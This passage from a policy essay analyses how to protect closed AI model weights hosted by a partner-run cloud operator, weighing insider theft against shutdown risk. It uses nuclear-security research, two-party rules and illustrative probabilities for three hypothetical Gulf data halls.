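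RAND counts a security layer as independent only if it should hold even when every other layer has failed completely, and it wants testers to attack each layer separately. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Two companies that rely on the same hypervisor share a single layer of protection against a hypervisor flaw, however many people approve each login. RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

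Beckett wanted Google and its partner to have equal access to the same measurements, computed in the same way, so both could trust them. That makes sense for settling arguments about uptime, but the companies would be better able to catch a thief if they measured some things separately, because one wrong figure in a shared set would mislead both.

Most of the research on whether people fail together comes from nuclear security, where a single insider can also do irreversible harm. In 2004 the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could make a nuclear site less secure for three reasons. One of the added guards might be an insider who defeats the others (a common-mode error). Guards may work less carefully because they count on each other (social shirking). Managers who feel safer may take bigger risks (overcompensation). The designer and psychologist Don Norman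 agreed in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), writing that experts as well as amateurs often weaken the systems they mean to protect.

Each of Sagan's reasons has a counterpart in a partner-run cloud. One of the administrators the operator adds may steal the weights. S3NS may inspect an update less closely because Google has already tested it, and Google's testers may assume that S3NS will catch what they miss. A developer reassured by having two companies on guard may upload a more valuable model.

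Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security system as it gained guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often these effects occur in practice.

There are cases of both shirking and shared pressure. In August 2007, American air force crews unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody missed them for about 36 hours. Several teams in a row had skipped or botched the check that would have revealed the warheads. In December 2004, a gang robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault took two employees. The gang took both men's families hostage and left with about £26 million. The two employees were very unlikely to decide independently to rob their bank, but that had no bearing on the risk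 that someone would coerce them both.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replies to Sagan in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*. He accepts that a larger force is more likely to include an insider. But a very small force may not have enough people for a two-man rule, and a larger one can ensure that nobody is ever alone at the critical point. He notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule. As in the arithmetic, extra people increase the risk when any of them can act alone and reduce it when several have to act together.

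Neither Sagan nor Bunn had much data. *Insider Threats* (2017), a transcript from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, records Sagan saying at the launch of a later book with Bunn that their exchange had made them realize how little good empirical work on insiders existed. The two went on to collect past mistakes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which describes serious insider problems as relatively rare. That rarity is good for the developer, but it also means nobody can estimate the chances above from experience, especially for a kind of cloud that is only a few years old.

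The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence, such as recruiting employees, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. They were judging the theft of research methods, which an employee can memorize, so the finding applies less well to terabytes of weights. But an attacker who can recruit an administrator at the operator can also try to recruit one at the technology owner.

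Splitting the roles between employers in two countries should still help. Two administrators at the same telecom company share a boss, a workplace and a police force. An administrator in Dubai and an engineer in Texas share none of these, so a threat or legal order that works on one is less likely to work on the other. This advantage depends on the two not relying on the same software to see what they are approving.

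### Theft gets harder and shutdown gets easier

Requiring two parties to agree lowers the chance of theft but lets either one stop the service by refusing. Suppose the same 2 and 4 percent are also the yearly chances that the technology owner and the operator, respectively, refuse or are unable to unlock the weights. The chance that at least one of them fails and the service stops is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.96, or 5.9 percent a year.

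The invented numbers give these results for three possible rules. The third adds the contractor, with its 1 percent.

| Who must agree to unlock the weights | Theft in a year | Shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technology owner alone | 2% | 2% |
| Technology owner and operator | 0.08% | 5.9% |
| Any two of the three | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The last row relies on an established cryptographic technique that splits a key into three parts so that any two will open a file. A developer could keep one part, give another to the operator and deposit the third with a neutral company in another country. If the developer dropped the ministry as a customer, the operator and the neutral company could still restart the model. The developer might not agree to this arrangement for that reason. The two of them could also unlock the weights for a thief.

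Splitting the key also wouldn't prevent the operator from cutting the power, so the operator's 4 percent remains under any key rule. The shutdown figure in the last row covers only refusals to unlock.

Nuclear commanders know this as the always/never dilemma. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage saying that American leaders demanded that the military's nuclear forces always be effective, even after a devastating attack, and never have a serious accident or an unauthorized use. Locks and second signatures help prevent accidents and unauthorized use, but they also make it harder to ensure that the forces will work when needed.

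RAND explicitly puts security above availability at SL5, so engineers may never plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a running service. That is reasonable for a laboratory guarding its most dangerous model, but a ministry that uses the model to help pay benefits would probably allow exceptions.

Much of the lost time may come from ordinary faults rather than from anyone refusing to act. Beckett writes that some repairs one company considers routine have to go to the other because the operator isn't permitted to make them. Better training increased the share of incidents the partner could handle alone, but it couldn't remove this limit. Faults that need both companies will tend to last longer than those that need only one.

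Theft of the weights also does more lasting harm than a shutdown. The ministry can recover from a week without the model, especially if it has a spare, but the developer can't recover from a theft. This is a good reason to accept more shutdown risk in exchange for a little less theft risk, though the ministry bears most of the shutdown risk and the developer most of the theft risk.

### One model in three Gulf data halls

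Suppose an American developer wants to serve an Emirati ministry with a closed model and must choose among three data halls near Abu Dhabi. In the first, an American cloud company owns the equipment and employs all the administrators. In the second, a local telecom company runs the hall on Oracle Alloy, as du does. In the third, a local company runs everything on software it put together itself.

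An American-run data hall is a realistic option. When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in 2025, the plan was for G42 to build the site and OpenAI and Oracle to operate it.

The calculation also needs the chance that the Emirati government orders a local company to copy the weights and the company obeys. Suppose it is 5 percent a year, which is another invented number. The American company's chance of losing the weights is still 2 percent, and the local company's is still 4 percent.

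| Data hall | Who could copy the weights alone | Yearly chance without orders | With orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-run | The American company | 2% | 2% |
| Alloy, where either company suffices | Oracle or the operator | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Alloy, where both are needed | Neither | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| Locally run | The local company | 4% | 8.8% |

Because the American company is assumed to refuse the order, the figure for the American-run hall does not rise. This assumption is too favorable, since the company probably employs local technicians and the police could enter the building. The 0.18 percent is also too low because it leaves out shared flaws.

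The licensed cloud involves two companies that answer to different governments, so it is the worst of the three halls if either company can reach the weights alone and the best if both must act. The locally run hall has fewer parties, which helps a little, but nobody outside the country could object to an order or even notice it.

Alloy, as Oracle now documents it, is probably closer to the either-party row. Oracle doesn't list Alloy among the products covered by its Operator Access Control tool, which in any case gives only the customer a veto. To get a two-party rule, the developer would need several terms written into the contracts.

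- Oracle's engineers need the operator's approval for each login to the machines that hold the weights.
- The operator's administrators need Oracle's approval in the same way, and can't grant themselves an exception.
- The weights are readable only on servers with confidential computing, and the developer holds the key.
- Nobody opens a server without a witness from the other company.

The last condition is more practical than it sounds. Oracle says an Alloy region can start with three racks, so the developer's servers might fill only a few cabinets, each of which could have two locks and a camera. It would be harder to get Oracle to station or hire somebody to hold the second key around the clock, and to get the operator to accept a foreign company's lock in its own building.

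Even if all four conditions were met, the operator could cut the power, Oracle could cut off the region, and the developer could withhold the key. The Emirati government could close the building, and the American government could order the developer to end the service. The developer might well accept these risks, since none of these actions would give anyone else the weights. But five organizations in two countries could each stop the ministry's casework, compared with perhaps two if the ministry ran an open model in the locally run hall. The ministry might reasonably use the closed model only for work that can wait.
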